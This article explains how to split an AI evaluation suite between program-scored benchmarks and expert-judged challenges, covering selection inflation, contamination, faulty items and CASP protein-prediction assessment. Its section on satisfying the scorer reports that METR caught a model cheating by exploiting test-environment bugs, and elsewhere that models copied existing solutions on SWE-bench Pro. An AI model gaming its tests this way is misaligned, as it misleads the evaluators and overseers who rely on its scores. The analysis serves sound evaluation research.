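# How to divide an AI evaluation suite between well-posed benchmarks and expert-judged open-ended challenges

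## What is the difference between a well-posed benchmark and an open-ended challenge?

An AI evaluation suite is a set of tests run together to support conclusions about an AI system, such as that it can do a certain kind of work or that it does it better than last year's model. Developers publish results from such tests when they release a model, and governments have begun to use them too. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues) gives the UK's AI Safety Institute and the EU AI Act as examples. Most of the tests are benchmarks. A benchmark combines a set of tasks with a metric, and researchers adopt it as a shared way of comparing systems.

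The designers of a well-posed benchmark fix the task, the permitted resources and the scoring rule in advance, so that scoring needs no discretion. Open-ended challenges have many acceptable results, or none known in advance, so someone has to judge what the system produced.

FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how much a benchmark's designers must specify to make a problem well-posed. It is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the system under test receives a question and the required answer type, and submits a short Python function that outputs the answer. It may run Python code with a listed set of libraries, for at most 30 seconds per call. It may use up to a million tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write), but must submit its answer once it reaches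 660,000. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none.

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes two jobs that a researcher at Epoch tried to hand over to AI systems. The first was to replicate the interactive web interface of a complex economic model, and the second was to analyse a dataset and write an article about it worth publishing. The article has no answer key. Two good articles on the same data might have hardly a sentence in common, so an editor would have to read both to judge them.

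### How tightly the task is specified, and how the result is checked

Evaluation tasks differ in two separate properties, so they don't fit on a single scale from exact, machine-marked questions to vague, human-marked ones. One property is how tightly the setters have specified the task, up to and including the answer. The other is how someone checks the result. A program may check it. A person or an AI grader (a language model that scores another system's output) may grade it against a rubric, which is a written list of conditions for the work to meet. Or an expert may read the whole thing and give an overall verdict.

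Mathematics has the clearest examples of a less obvious combination, a fixed task graded by experts. The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, set exactly stated problems that required proofs as answers. Epoch AI recounts that official judges graded the AI systems' proofs by the same criteria they applied to human contestants. In First Proof, mathematicians likewise judge AI-written proofs of fixed, research-level statements.

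Conversely, a computer can sometimes check answers to problems whose setters don't know the answer. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 from a list of problems linked to the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. A system has to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, so no mathematician needs to check it.

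The remaining entries in the table involve professional work. Harvey LAB-AA consists of legal assignments. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, a submission must meet every requirement of a detailed brief, and an invented citation reduces the score to zero. CRUX is a collaboration of researchers who run evaluations "in real-world environments where success cannot be neatly specified or automatically graded", as quoted by Epoch AI.

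| | A program checks | A grader applies listed criteria | Experts give an overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tight: exact statement, answer known to the setters** | FrontierMath Tier 4: return the right mathematical object | 2025 Mathematical Olympiad: proofs marked by the contest's own criteria | First Proof: a proof of a fixed research-level statement |
| **Open: many acceptable results, or none known in advance** | FrontierMath Erdős: settle an unsolved conjecture in Lean | Harvey LAB-AA: legal work that must meet every requirement | CRUX: real-world projects with no neat definition of success |

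The rows are a matter of degree. An Erdős problem is stated exactly, and only the answer is missing. Scoring it needs no discretion, so it behaves like a well-posed item for most practical purposes, including budgeting. As a rough guide, the column determines how slow and costly a test is to mark, while the row has more to do with how closely the test resembles ordinary work. People arguing about "benchmarks versus real tasks" often conflate the two.

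### Reliability, validity and Goodhart's law

Reliability is how far repeated measurements, or different judges, give the same result. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilos, then 74, then 69 within a minute is unreliable. Program scoring is reliable almost by design, since the same output gets the same mark every time, though the system being tested may produce a different output on the next run. AI graders are less reliable. In *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Shbita (2026) found that one AI grader's scores for the same outputs varied by up to 2% from run to run on ComplexBench, a test of how well models follow complicated instructions.

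Validity is how well a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. *Position* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as how well an assessment measures the outcome its designers intended. A bathroom scale can give consistent readings and still be useless for measuring its owner's fitness.

A test can easily give consistent scores without measuring what it is meant to measure. IFEval is an instruction-following benchmark scored by a program that checks things like length and the presence of keywords. Zhou and Shbita ran it on a dummy that outputs "AAA" for every instruction. The dummy scored 17.55, against 19.72 for GPT-2, an early language model. The program would give the dummy the same score on every run, but that score would still be a wrong estimate of how well the dummy follows instructions.

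Their comparison of six instruction-following benchmarks shows a trade-off between objective scoring and natural instructions. Only IFEval, which is scored entirely by rules, rates as objective and reproducible, but its instructions are unnatural. The three benchmarks with natural instructions all rely on AI graders.

Goodhart's law is that a measure becomes worse when people use it as a target. A call centre that pays its staff by the number of calls they finish will get more finished calls, many of them because staff hung up on customers. In AI, raising a score without raising the ability behind it is usually called gaming. Zhou and Shbita point to a public training dataset that has the same structure as IFEval's test items. A model trained on it may do well on IFEval but poorly on an unfamiliar kind of instruction. Expert panels can become targets too, but developers can optimise much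 more easily against a score they can compute overnight, as often as they like.

### Well-posed does not mean easy, or correct

A well-posed question can still be very hard, because the term describes only the question's form. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. The Erdős problems are harder still. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, solved two of the 68 (3%), and the four other systems that Adamczewski and Bloom tested solved none.

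An exact scoring rule also does not guarantee a correct answer key, since a program can apply a wrong key consistently. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, even though expert mathematicians had written and vetted them. Benchmark quality also varies widely. Reuel and colleagues assessed 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria in 2024 and found that most did not report the statistical significance of their results.

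### Two benchmarks that ran out in months

A benchmark is saturated when most of its items have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between current systems. Benchmarks now saturate very quickly, even those designed to last.

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. Epoch AI later reported 13% for GPT-5 Pro (*FrontierMath Tier 4*) and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro (*GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on the corrected set, which would be 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that the model then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

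The first and last scores in that series come from slightly different versions of the test. Epoch corrected twelve of the original fifty problems and dropped seven, so a system could have lost points in 2025 for right answers. This cannot explain much of the rise, because even if all nineteen flawed problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% on the whole set would be only about 8% on the sound problems. Leaked answers could also have raised scores, since OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original tier. However, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 55% on the twenty problems that Epoch had held back and only 25% on those OpenAI could see. The samples are small, but the difference is the opposite of what leaks would be expected to produce, at least for models up to GPT-5.4 Pro.

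Scores rose faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it. Humans can solve all of the environments. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reported in the paper introducing it that the best AI score at the March 2026 release was 0.50%. By September, Astra had scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

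It also scored 99.9% on the same day. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what the model can carry over from one move to the next. ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets a model keep only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. With reasoning effort set to maximum in both cases, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter harness. OpenAI had already reported a similar effect with an earlier model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

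TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. The puzzles were the same, but the different harnesses made them different tests. The definition of a well-posed item should therefore include the permitted resources.

Scores have risen further since. ARC Prize's *Results* list 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, both in November 2026, and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These scores are close to Astra's with the more generous harness, so 62.7% remains the safer figure to compare with March's 0.50%. The benchmark still separates weaker systems from strong ones (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 5.81%), but it is no longer much use for ranking the leaders.

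A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 may not show how well a model works in ordinary use. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) relays complaints that GPT-6.2 Astra interrupts long tasks with odd questions and repeats steps in loops. These are second-hand anecdotes from the days after a launch, so they are weak evidence. But ARC Prize itself describes the environments as closed-ended and accepts that they do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

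Saturation alone doesn't justify hiring experts, because designers can replace a test that has become too easy with a harder one that a computer can still grade, as the Erdős problems show. Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that short, text-only, easily graded questions that human experts can answer no longer make a viable benchmark, but that a designer need give up only one of those properties, and it need not be easy grading. (The same article listed visual puzzles, with ARC-AGI as an arguable example, among the kinds of test that were "far from saturated", which looked optimistic four months later.) The better argument for open-ended challenges is validity. Suppose a suite is meant to show that a system can do a lawyer's or a researcher's job. A good part of that job is work for which nobody has an answer key, and a suite made up only of items with exact scoring rules leaves it out.

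### The question in practical terms

Anyone who builds a suite has to decide how many items of each kind to include, how much money to spend on each kind, and how much weight each kind should carry in the final conclusion. These proportions can differ. For example, in a suite with 400 problems scored by a program and four projects judged by experts, the projects make up about 1% of the items. They might easily take more than half of the money, and their results could carry any weight in the conclusion, from none to a veto.

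The program-scored part also costs money. Astra's best run on the Standard harness of ARC-AGI-3 cost about $26,000, and the Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 each, can cost up to $20,400 per system tested. Money spent on another such run can't pay experts to read answers. To support a given conclusion about a given system, what share of the items, money and weight should go to each kind of test?

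## How do well-posed benchmarks get gamed or go wrong, and by how much?

The weight a program-scored benchmark deserves depends on how wrong its scores can be. Errors can make a system look better or worse than it is, and adding items reduces only some of them.

### Publishing the best of many attempts

Suppose a developer tests 50 variants of a model on a 200-item benchmark and publishes only the highest score. Assume the variants are equally good, each with a 50% chance of solving any given item. Luck alone will spread their scores around 50%, with a standard error (the typical distance from the true value) of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 50 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 2.25 standard errors above the mean. So the developer can expect to publish a score of about 58%, which is 8 points above the model's true rate.

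The inflation depends on the number of variants and items. The table keeps the other assumptions the same. Its 41-item column matches the number of private problems in FrontierMath Tier 4.

| Equally good variants tried | 41 items | 200 items | 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points too high | 2 points | 0.6 points |
| 10 | 12 points | 5 points | 1.7 points |
| 50 | 18 points | 8 points | 2.5 points |

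Picking the highest-scoring variant inflates scores most on small tests, so it is a problem for expert-judged challenges too. If experts pass or fail two equally good variants on four projects, and each variant has an even chance of passing each project, the higher score will be about 14 percentage points above the true pass rate of 50% on average.

These are upper estimates because they treat each variant's luck as independent. If all 50 variants solved the same 100 items and failed the other 100, they would all score 50%, and picking the highest scorer would not inflate the result. Variants of one model tend to succeed and fail on many of the same items, which reduces the inflation, and *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes this effect.

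The best-documented real case comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena isn't a well-posed benchmark, because the public does the judging, but selection inflates any noisy score in the same way. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena let a few companies test several variants privately and that each company could publish only the score of the variant it preferred. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. As an experiment, they also entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models scored between them.

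LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the two scores' margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap. That is correct, but it supports the complaint as much as it answers it, because a company with many variants can publish whichever one scored well by chance.

The two sides are far apart on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it, and give a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena puts it at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena's side, objects that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and choosing a variant that really is better is not an error. For luck alone, LMArena's figure looks about right. A score from 3,000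 votes has a standard error of roughly 6 points, and 2.25 times that is about 14. But with scores as loose as those of the two identical copies, the best of 27 equal variants would come out a little over 20 points too high. (Neither side is neutral. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.)

Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows companies to test several variants privately. But Arena now labels such a model's score preliminary until enough people have voted after its release. This is a good remedy because a variant that was lucky once is no more likely than the others to be lucky again.

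### Contamination

A system can also do well on an item because the item or its answer was in its training data. SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 real issues from open-source software projects, had this weakness from the start. The system receives the code and a description of the issue, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. The original fixes are public, so developers who train on public code are likely to include them.

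OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) used GPT-5 to question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to test whether they had memorized the benchmark's tasks. For some tasks, each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description. The Google model did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

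It is much harder to say how many points contamination added, and OpenAI gives no estimate. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If it solved all 31 from memory, contamination added about 6 points to its score, as much as the best published score had risen in six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). The true figure could be lower, because a good programmer can sometimes guess an unstated requirement, or higher, because memory may have helped with ordinary tasks too.

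Contamination is also hard to distinguish from knowledge. On one of the 31 tasks, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned an option added in a later version of the software, and the tests required that option. A human expert on the software might also have known about it.

Total scores are little help in detecting leaked questions. Jiang and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, where average scores kept rising, which could mean better models, leaked questions or both. They want evaluators to publish results for each question. Test designers in education already monitor such results, and if a question suddenly becomes easier while similar ones don't, they have reason to suspect a leak.

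### Satisfying the scorer instead of the task

Developers cause selection and contamination, deliberately or not. But a capable system can also raise its own score during the test by finding a way to get credit without doing the task.

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. It tries to estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

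The estimate then depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure underrates a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving it out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

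METR regards none of the three figures as robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but it had to rely on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. (OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says that it didn't change its conclusions as a result.)

Scoring a well-posed item is supposed to require no judgment. Here a program marked the answers, but METR still had to decide which passes were legitimate, and that decision mattered far more than the sampling error. More tasks of the same kind would not have helped, since the model could have cheated on those too. It is also unclear how stable the cheating rate is, because METR believes the wording of the instructions can affect it.

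METR's figures also cover only the cheating it detected. If a later model cheats just as often but less visibly, its score will look normal. Human judges and rubrics can be gamed too, so replacing the scoring program with a person doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

### Faulty items

Some benchmarks contain items that mark correct answers as wrong. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

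The most common fault was a test that required a detail the task description never mentioned. In one case the tests called a function by a name the description never gave, so a working solution failed if it used another name. In other cases the tests covered more than the description did. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, where faults are likely to be concentrated. But the 82 faulty problems are still 16.4% of the whole set. If no system could pass them honestly, the highest score a system could honestly reach would be 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so the last few points were more or less meaningless. OpenAI had already cleaned this set once. In 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept only 500.

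In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. Later that year, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision on each, classing 200 (27.4% of all public tasks) as broken. Five engineers per task also reviewed the same 286 and classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

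The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If nobody could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would have been around 70%, so models must have been passing many of them. Part of the explanation is that some tests were too lenient and let incomplete fixes through. The engineers most often chose this as the problem in 9.4% of all tasks. But leaving those out still puts about 25% of the tasks in the broken category, and 80.3% is more than the remaining 75%. Models were apparently passing some tasks with unfair tests or misleading instructions, whether by a good guess or by less legitimate means. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied existing solutions instead of solving the tasks.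 (Whether a project's maintainers would accept code that passes is a further question.)

FrontierMath's errors also made models look worse than they were. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, which together make up the 42% with errors. If every one of those errors would have caused a right answer to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58% on the old version. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores on the corrected version were higher across the board but the ranking of the models was similar.

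Faulty items can make absolute scores badly wrong while barely affecting comparisons between models. Errors in absolute scores matter when a decision depends on whether a system has reached a certain level. OpenAI, for example, uses evaluations in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, where a score that is too low may be more dangerous than one that is too high.

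### Evidence that reuse does little harm

Machine-learning researchers have long worried about a slower kind of selection, in which a whole field uses the same test set for years. A test score is a fair estimate of performance on new data only if nobody used the test set to choose the model. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says that the test set should ideally stay in a "vault" until the end. In practice, researchers repeatedly tested their designs on the same data, kept what scored well and built on it.

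Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked how much damage this had done to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two sets of labelled pictures that researchers had used intensively for almost ten years. They built a new test set for each, following the original procedure as closely as they could, down to the image sources and the instructions to labellers. Then they ran old and new models on the original and new test sets. Accuracy on the new images was 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

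Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet and found that models scored lower on them, which they attributed to the new images being slightly harder. AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, a loss of 12.5 points. The model with the best original score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss of 10.7. The ranking hardly changed. If the models had overfitted, meaning that they had become good at the particular test images and not at recognising images in general, the newest ones should have lost the most, because they had the most tuning behind them. They tended to lose slightly less. When Recht and colleagues used only the easiest images they had collected, they could reproduce the original accuracies almost exactly.

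Roelofs et al. (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, used data from over a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a platform where contestants submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The organisers decide the final ranking with a separate test set, which they use only once. Roelofs et al. found little evidence that contestants had overfitted to the leaderboard, which would have made the two rankings diverge. Later work on ordinary machine-learning models is a little less reassuring. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that tuning a model's settings on the same data had made it at least slightly worse on new data in about 40% of runs.

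The 2019 results surprised many people. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, says its own authors were "deeply surprised" by them. The size of the test sets partly explains the results. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) notes that test sets in machine learning typically have at least ten thousand items. At that size the standard error is half a point, and even the best of a million equally good variants would score only about 2.4 points too high. The danger is greater in theory when researchers see each score before they design the next model, but the Kaggle contestants did this without much harm.

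### Does this apply to language models?

It probably applies to the kind of reuse that Recht and Roelofs studied. A developer who compares a few designs on a large benchmark and keeps the better one is unlikely to distort the ranking much. But several things have changed since 2019.

Many of today's benchmarks are much smaller than ImageNet. SWE-bench Verified has 500 items and FrontierMath Tier 4 has 41 private ones, so chance affects their scores far more. Researchers working on ImageNet also learned little more than a score from each test run, whereas a language model may have been trained on the questions and answers. And an image classifier can't interfere with the program that scores it, but an AI agent may be able to.

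Training on tasks that resemble the benchmark can also raise scores, even if no test items leak. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions in the same style. When Arena data made up 70% of the training mixture, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefit on other tasks was limited. LMArena objects that the result doesn't apply to Arena itself, because ArenaHard uses an AI grader instead of human voters. That is a fair defence of Arena, but it makes the experiment more relevant to fixed benchmarks. Nothing comparable happened in the 2019 studies, where the models learned from the official training images whether or not their designers cared about the ranking.

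Not every benchmark is compromised, though. GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the FrontierMath problems that OpenAI couldn't see than on those it could. Evaluators can also still check a benchmark with the method of Recht and colleagues, which is to write a second version by the same procedure and compare scores on the two. A drop across all models is weak evidence of gaming, since the new items may just be harder. It is more suspicious if newer models drop more than older ones, or if one company's models drop more than everyone else's.

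### Defences, and what they leave open

The usual protection against contamination is a hidden test set, which has three weaknesses. First, evaluators must send the questions to the model, so a developer that hosts its own model receives them. Singh and colleagues point out that companies that host their own models get every question Arena users put to those models.

Second, outsiders have to trust whoever keeps the secret. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses the risks of evaluation by private organisations that hide some or all of their methods. FrontierMath shows how this can go wrong even at a respected organisation. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that many of the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know about OpenAI's funding and access to the data. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's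 involvement, and didn't have it when it announced the benchmark in November 2024.

Third, outsiders can't check a secret answer key for mistakes, and FrontierMath's correction came about a year and a half after its announcement. Hiding the answers also doesn't stop a system from looking for them during the test, as METR found.

Limits on submissions reduce selection. Singh and colleagues suggest that each company test at most three variants at a time and be unable to withdraw a score. In the example with 200 items, the best of three equally good variants would score about 3 points too high instead of 8. But organisers can enforce a limit only if they run the test themselves, because a developer can run a public benchmark every night without anyone else knowing.

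Blum and Hardt proposed a cleverer limit, the Ladder, in 2015. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by more than a fixed step, and it rounds the score to a multiple of that step. Otherwise the contestant sees the previous best again. If the step is 4 points and the previous best is 48%, an entry that scores 51% changes nothing, and one that scores 57% appears as 56%. Contestants don't see small changes in their scores, most of which are noise, so they can't use them to fit their entries to the test set bit by bit.

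*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) tested variants of the Ladder against a simulated contestant who deliberately exploits the leaderboard. In comparison runs where the contestant saw every score in full, it overfit strongly when the outcomes had been shuffled so that there was nothing real to predict, but only moderately on a random split of the real data. That fits the Kaggle results, where most contestants were presumably trying to solve the actual problem.

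The Ladder doesn't remove luck, however. The luckiest of the 50 equal variants would score about 58%, and a 4-point step would let it onto the leaderboard. A step of more than 8 points would usually stop it, but would also hide any real improvement smaller than that. The rule suits large test sets with many contestants better than a suite of a few hundred items. It also doesn't address contamination, cheating or faulty items.

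Fresh items are a stronger defence. Epoch AI notes that a model whose training data ends before August 2026 can't have learned a solution to any of the Erdős problems, because all of them were still open then. Solutions will eventually reach later models' training data, so Epoch AI plans to leave out any problem solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the remaining problems. But the test will then shrink as it ages, and the remaining problems will tend to be the harder ones. If evaluators write new items instead, they have to pay for them each time, and the ImageNet experiment shows how hard it is to match the original difficulty.

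None of this repairs faulty items. Someone has to audit the benchmark to do that, and the faults they find depend partly on which items they check. OpenAI's first audit looked only at problems that a model often failed. This is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but it can easily miss tests that are too lenient, because wrong solutions to those problems are counted as successes, so an audit sample should also include items that systems pass.

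AI systems have reduced the work of auditing benchmarks, but they don't yet replace human reviewers. On SWE-bench Pro, engineers classed more tasks as broken than the AI-assisted process did. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and after human review the share with errors came to 42%. Human review takes a lot of work. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified took at least 828 individual reviews, with six engineers per problem, and the audit of SWE-bench Pro took about 1,430, with five per task. The budget for a program-scored benchmark therefore has to include experts, even though no expert marks the answers.

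## How did protein structure prediction divide work between scores and expert inspection?

Researchers who predict the shapes of proteins have combined computed scores with expert inspection for about three decades. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. Determining the shape by experiment takes a lot of work, so researchers have long tried to predict it from the sequence of amino acids. Every two years since 1994, many research groups have tested their methods on the same problems in CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. CASP's assessors have changed the division between scores and inspection several times, and they have usually explained why.

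### How a round works

*Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2007) describes the seventh round of CASP (CASP7), held in 2006. Laboratories told the organisers about structures they were about to publish, and the organisers released only the amino-acid sequences. Research teams usually had three weeks to submit predictions, and automatic servers had 48 hours. Assessors then compared the predictions with the experimental structures.

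The teams had to submit their predictions blind, before the structures were public, so no team could train its method on the answers. The organisers cancelled four targets because information about them came out early. The assessors dropped three more because the experimental structures were poor. That left 95 proteins containing 123 domains (parts of a protein that fold more or less independently).

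Each team could submit at most five predictions per protein and had to say which one it considered best, which limited how much a team could gain from luck. Independent assessors judged the results, and the organisers hid the teams' identities from them until the assessors had presented their findings to each other.

### The main score

CASP's main score is GDT_TS (Global Distance Test – Total Score), which kfidelis explained in *Discussion* (2018), a post on CASP's forum. A program overlays the predicted structure on the real one and calculates the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1 ångström of their true positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the size of an atom.) The program repeats this for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms, each time choosing the overlay that gives the highest percentage. GDT_TS is the average of the four percentages.

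Suppose a protein has 100 amino acids, and a prediction places 20 of them within 1 ångström of their experimentally determined positions, 40 within 2, 70 within 4 and 90 within 8. The prediction's GDT_TS is (20 + 40 + 70 + 90) ÷ 4 = 55. Scores above 50 indicate significant similarity, and scores below 20 indicate unrelated structures. One badly placed end of the chain can greatly increase the average error, but it lowers GDT_TS only in proportion to the number of amino acids it contains.

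However, very different predictions can have the same score. Another prediction that places 55 amino acids within 1 ångström and the other 45 more than 8 ångströms away also scores 55. The first prediction has the whole shape roughly right, while the second has about half of it almost perfect and the rest wrong. A biologist who wants to know what family the protein belongs to might prefer the first, and one who studies a particular site on its surface might prefer the second.

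### When scores were enough

For many targets, predictors can find a template, the known structure of a related protein. The template largely settles the overall shape, so predictions differ mainly in the details, which programs measure well. For CASP9 in 2010, Mariani and Schwede assessed the template-based predictions entirely by numerical scores (*CASP9 TBM Assessment*). They looked at some of the structures only to find problems and highlights.

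Expert judgment still affected the result, because the assessors wrote the rules. In some predictions, parts of the chain ran through each other, which is physically impossible. If more than 5% of a prediction's amino acids were involved in such overlaps, Mariani and Schwede gave it the average score for that target, which was also the lowest score anyone could get. They report that this rule and their more detailed scores had a significant influence on the final ranking. They had to decide on the rule only once, and a program could then apply it to thousands of predictions.

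Template-free targets were harder to score. Predictions for them were usually far from the true structure, and assessors traditionally judged them mainly by eye, with numerical tools as an aid. Most proteins consist largely of coils called helices and straighter stretches called strands. A prediction may arrange every helix and strand correctly but place them a few ångströms off. Its GDT_TS will be low even though the overall fold, which is the main problem, is correct.

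Template-free targets were a minority. The CASP7 assessors inspected 14 of them and four borderline cases, or about 15% of the round's domains.

### Three assessors who didn't see the scores

Jauch, Hock and colleagues (2007), in *Assessment of CASP7 structure predictions for template free targets*, directly compared inspection with scoring. Three assessors independently examined the predictions without seeing GDT_TS or any other numerical measure. The predictions they considered best tended to be in the top few percent by GDT_TS, but typically did not have the highest score.

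CASP7 received roughly 500 three-dimensional predictions per target, so the top few percent would be perhaps 10 to 20 of them. Assessors could therefore use GDT_TS to eliminate well over 90% of the predictions with little risk of losing the best one, but they couldn't reliably use it to choose between those that remained. Moult and colleagues similarly concluded that GDT_TS is useful for making a short list but that the final ranking needs visual inspection.

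The disagreement does not prove that the assessors were right. Everyone knew the true structure by then, so the assessors' judgments and the program's scores differed only in which errors they weighted most heavily, and nobody had a third measure to settle which weighting was better. The assessors also sensed that template-free prediction had improved since the previous round, but they could not demonstrate it objectively.

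### Turning inspection into a program

Inspecting hundreds of predictions per target is slow, so the CASP9 assessors of free modelling (FM), or prediction without a template, first made their inspection more systematic and then automated it. In their assessment slides, *FM in CASP9*, Kinch, Shi and colleagues show how they did this for a small protein called T0531.

The assessors first listed the important parts of the structure, which were three helices, three strands and some chemical bonds that hold the chain together. They scored predictions with what was essentially a rubric, giving points for forming each part correctly, putting it in the right place and making the right contacts, up to a maximum of 26. They then inspected all 661 predictions by hand.

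The assessors ranked the prediction with the highest GDT_TS, 42.7, only fifth by manual inspection, noting that it was compacted and not "protein-like". The prediction they ranked first had a GDT_TS of 38.7, but its three strands were arranged correctly. Kinch and colleagues described a tradeoff between another pair of predictions, where the one with the better GDT_TS had good local detail but lacked a strand, while the other had its parts in good positions but was poor in detail.

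They scored 15 domains by hand in this way. Qian Cong, a graduate student in the group, then wrote a program to imitate the manual scoring. It works in three steps:

1. It finds the helices and strands in the true structure, represents each one as an arrow, and notes the points where they touch.
2. It marks the same stretches and points in the prediction.
3. It compares the two structures on six features: the positions of the parts, their lengths, the angles between them, the key contacts between them, the contacts across the whole chain, and whether each amino acid is in the right kind of part.

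Each feature has its own formula. For position, the program measures how far a part is from the centre of the protein. If the true distance is P and the prediction is wrong by d, the part scores 1 ÷ (1 + (d ÷ 0.5P)²). A helix that should be 10 ångströms from the centre but is 15 away scores 0.5, and one that is 20 away scores 0.2. The program combines the six features with equal weights into the Quality Control Score, or QCS. (The initials are also Qian Cong's.)

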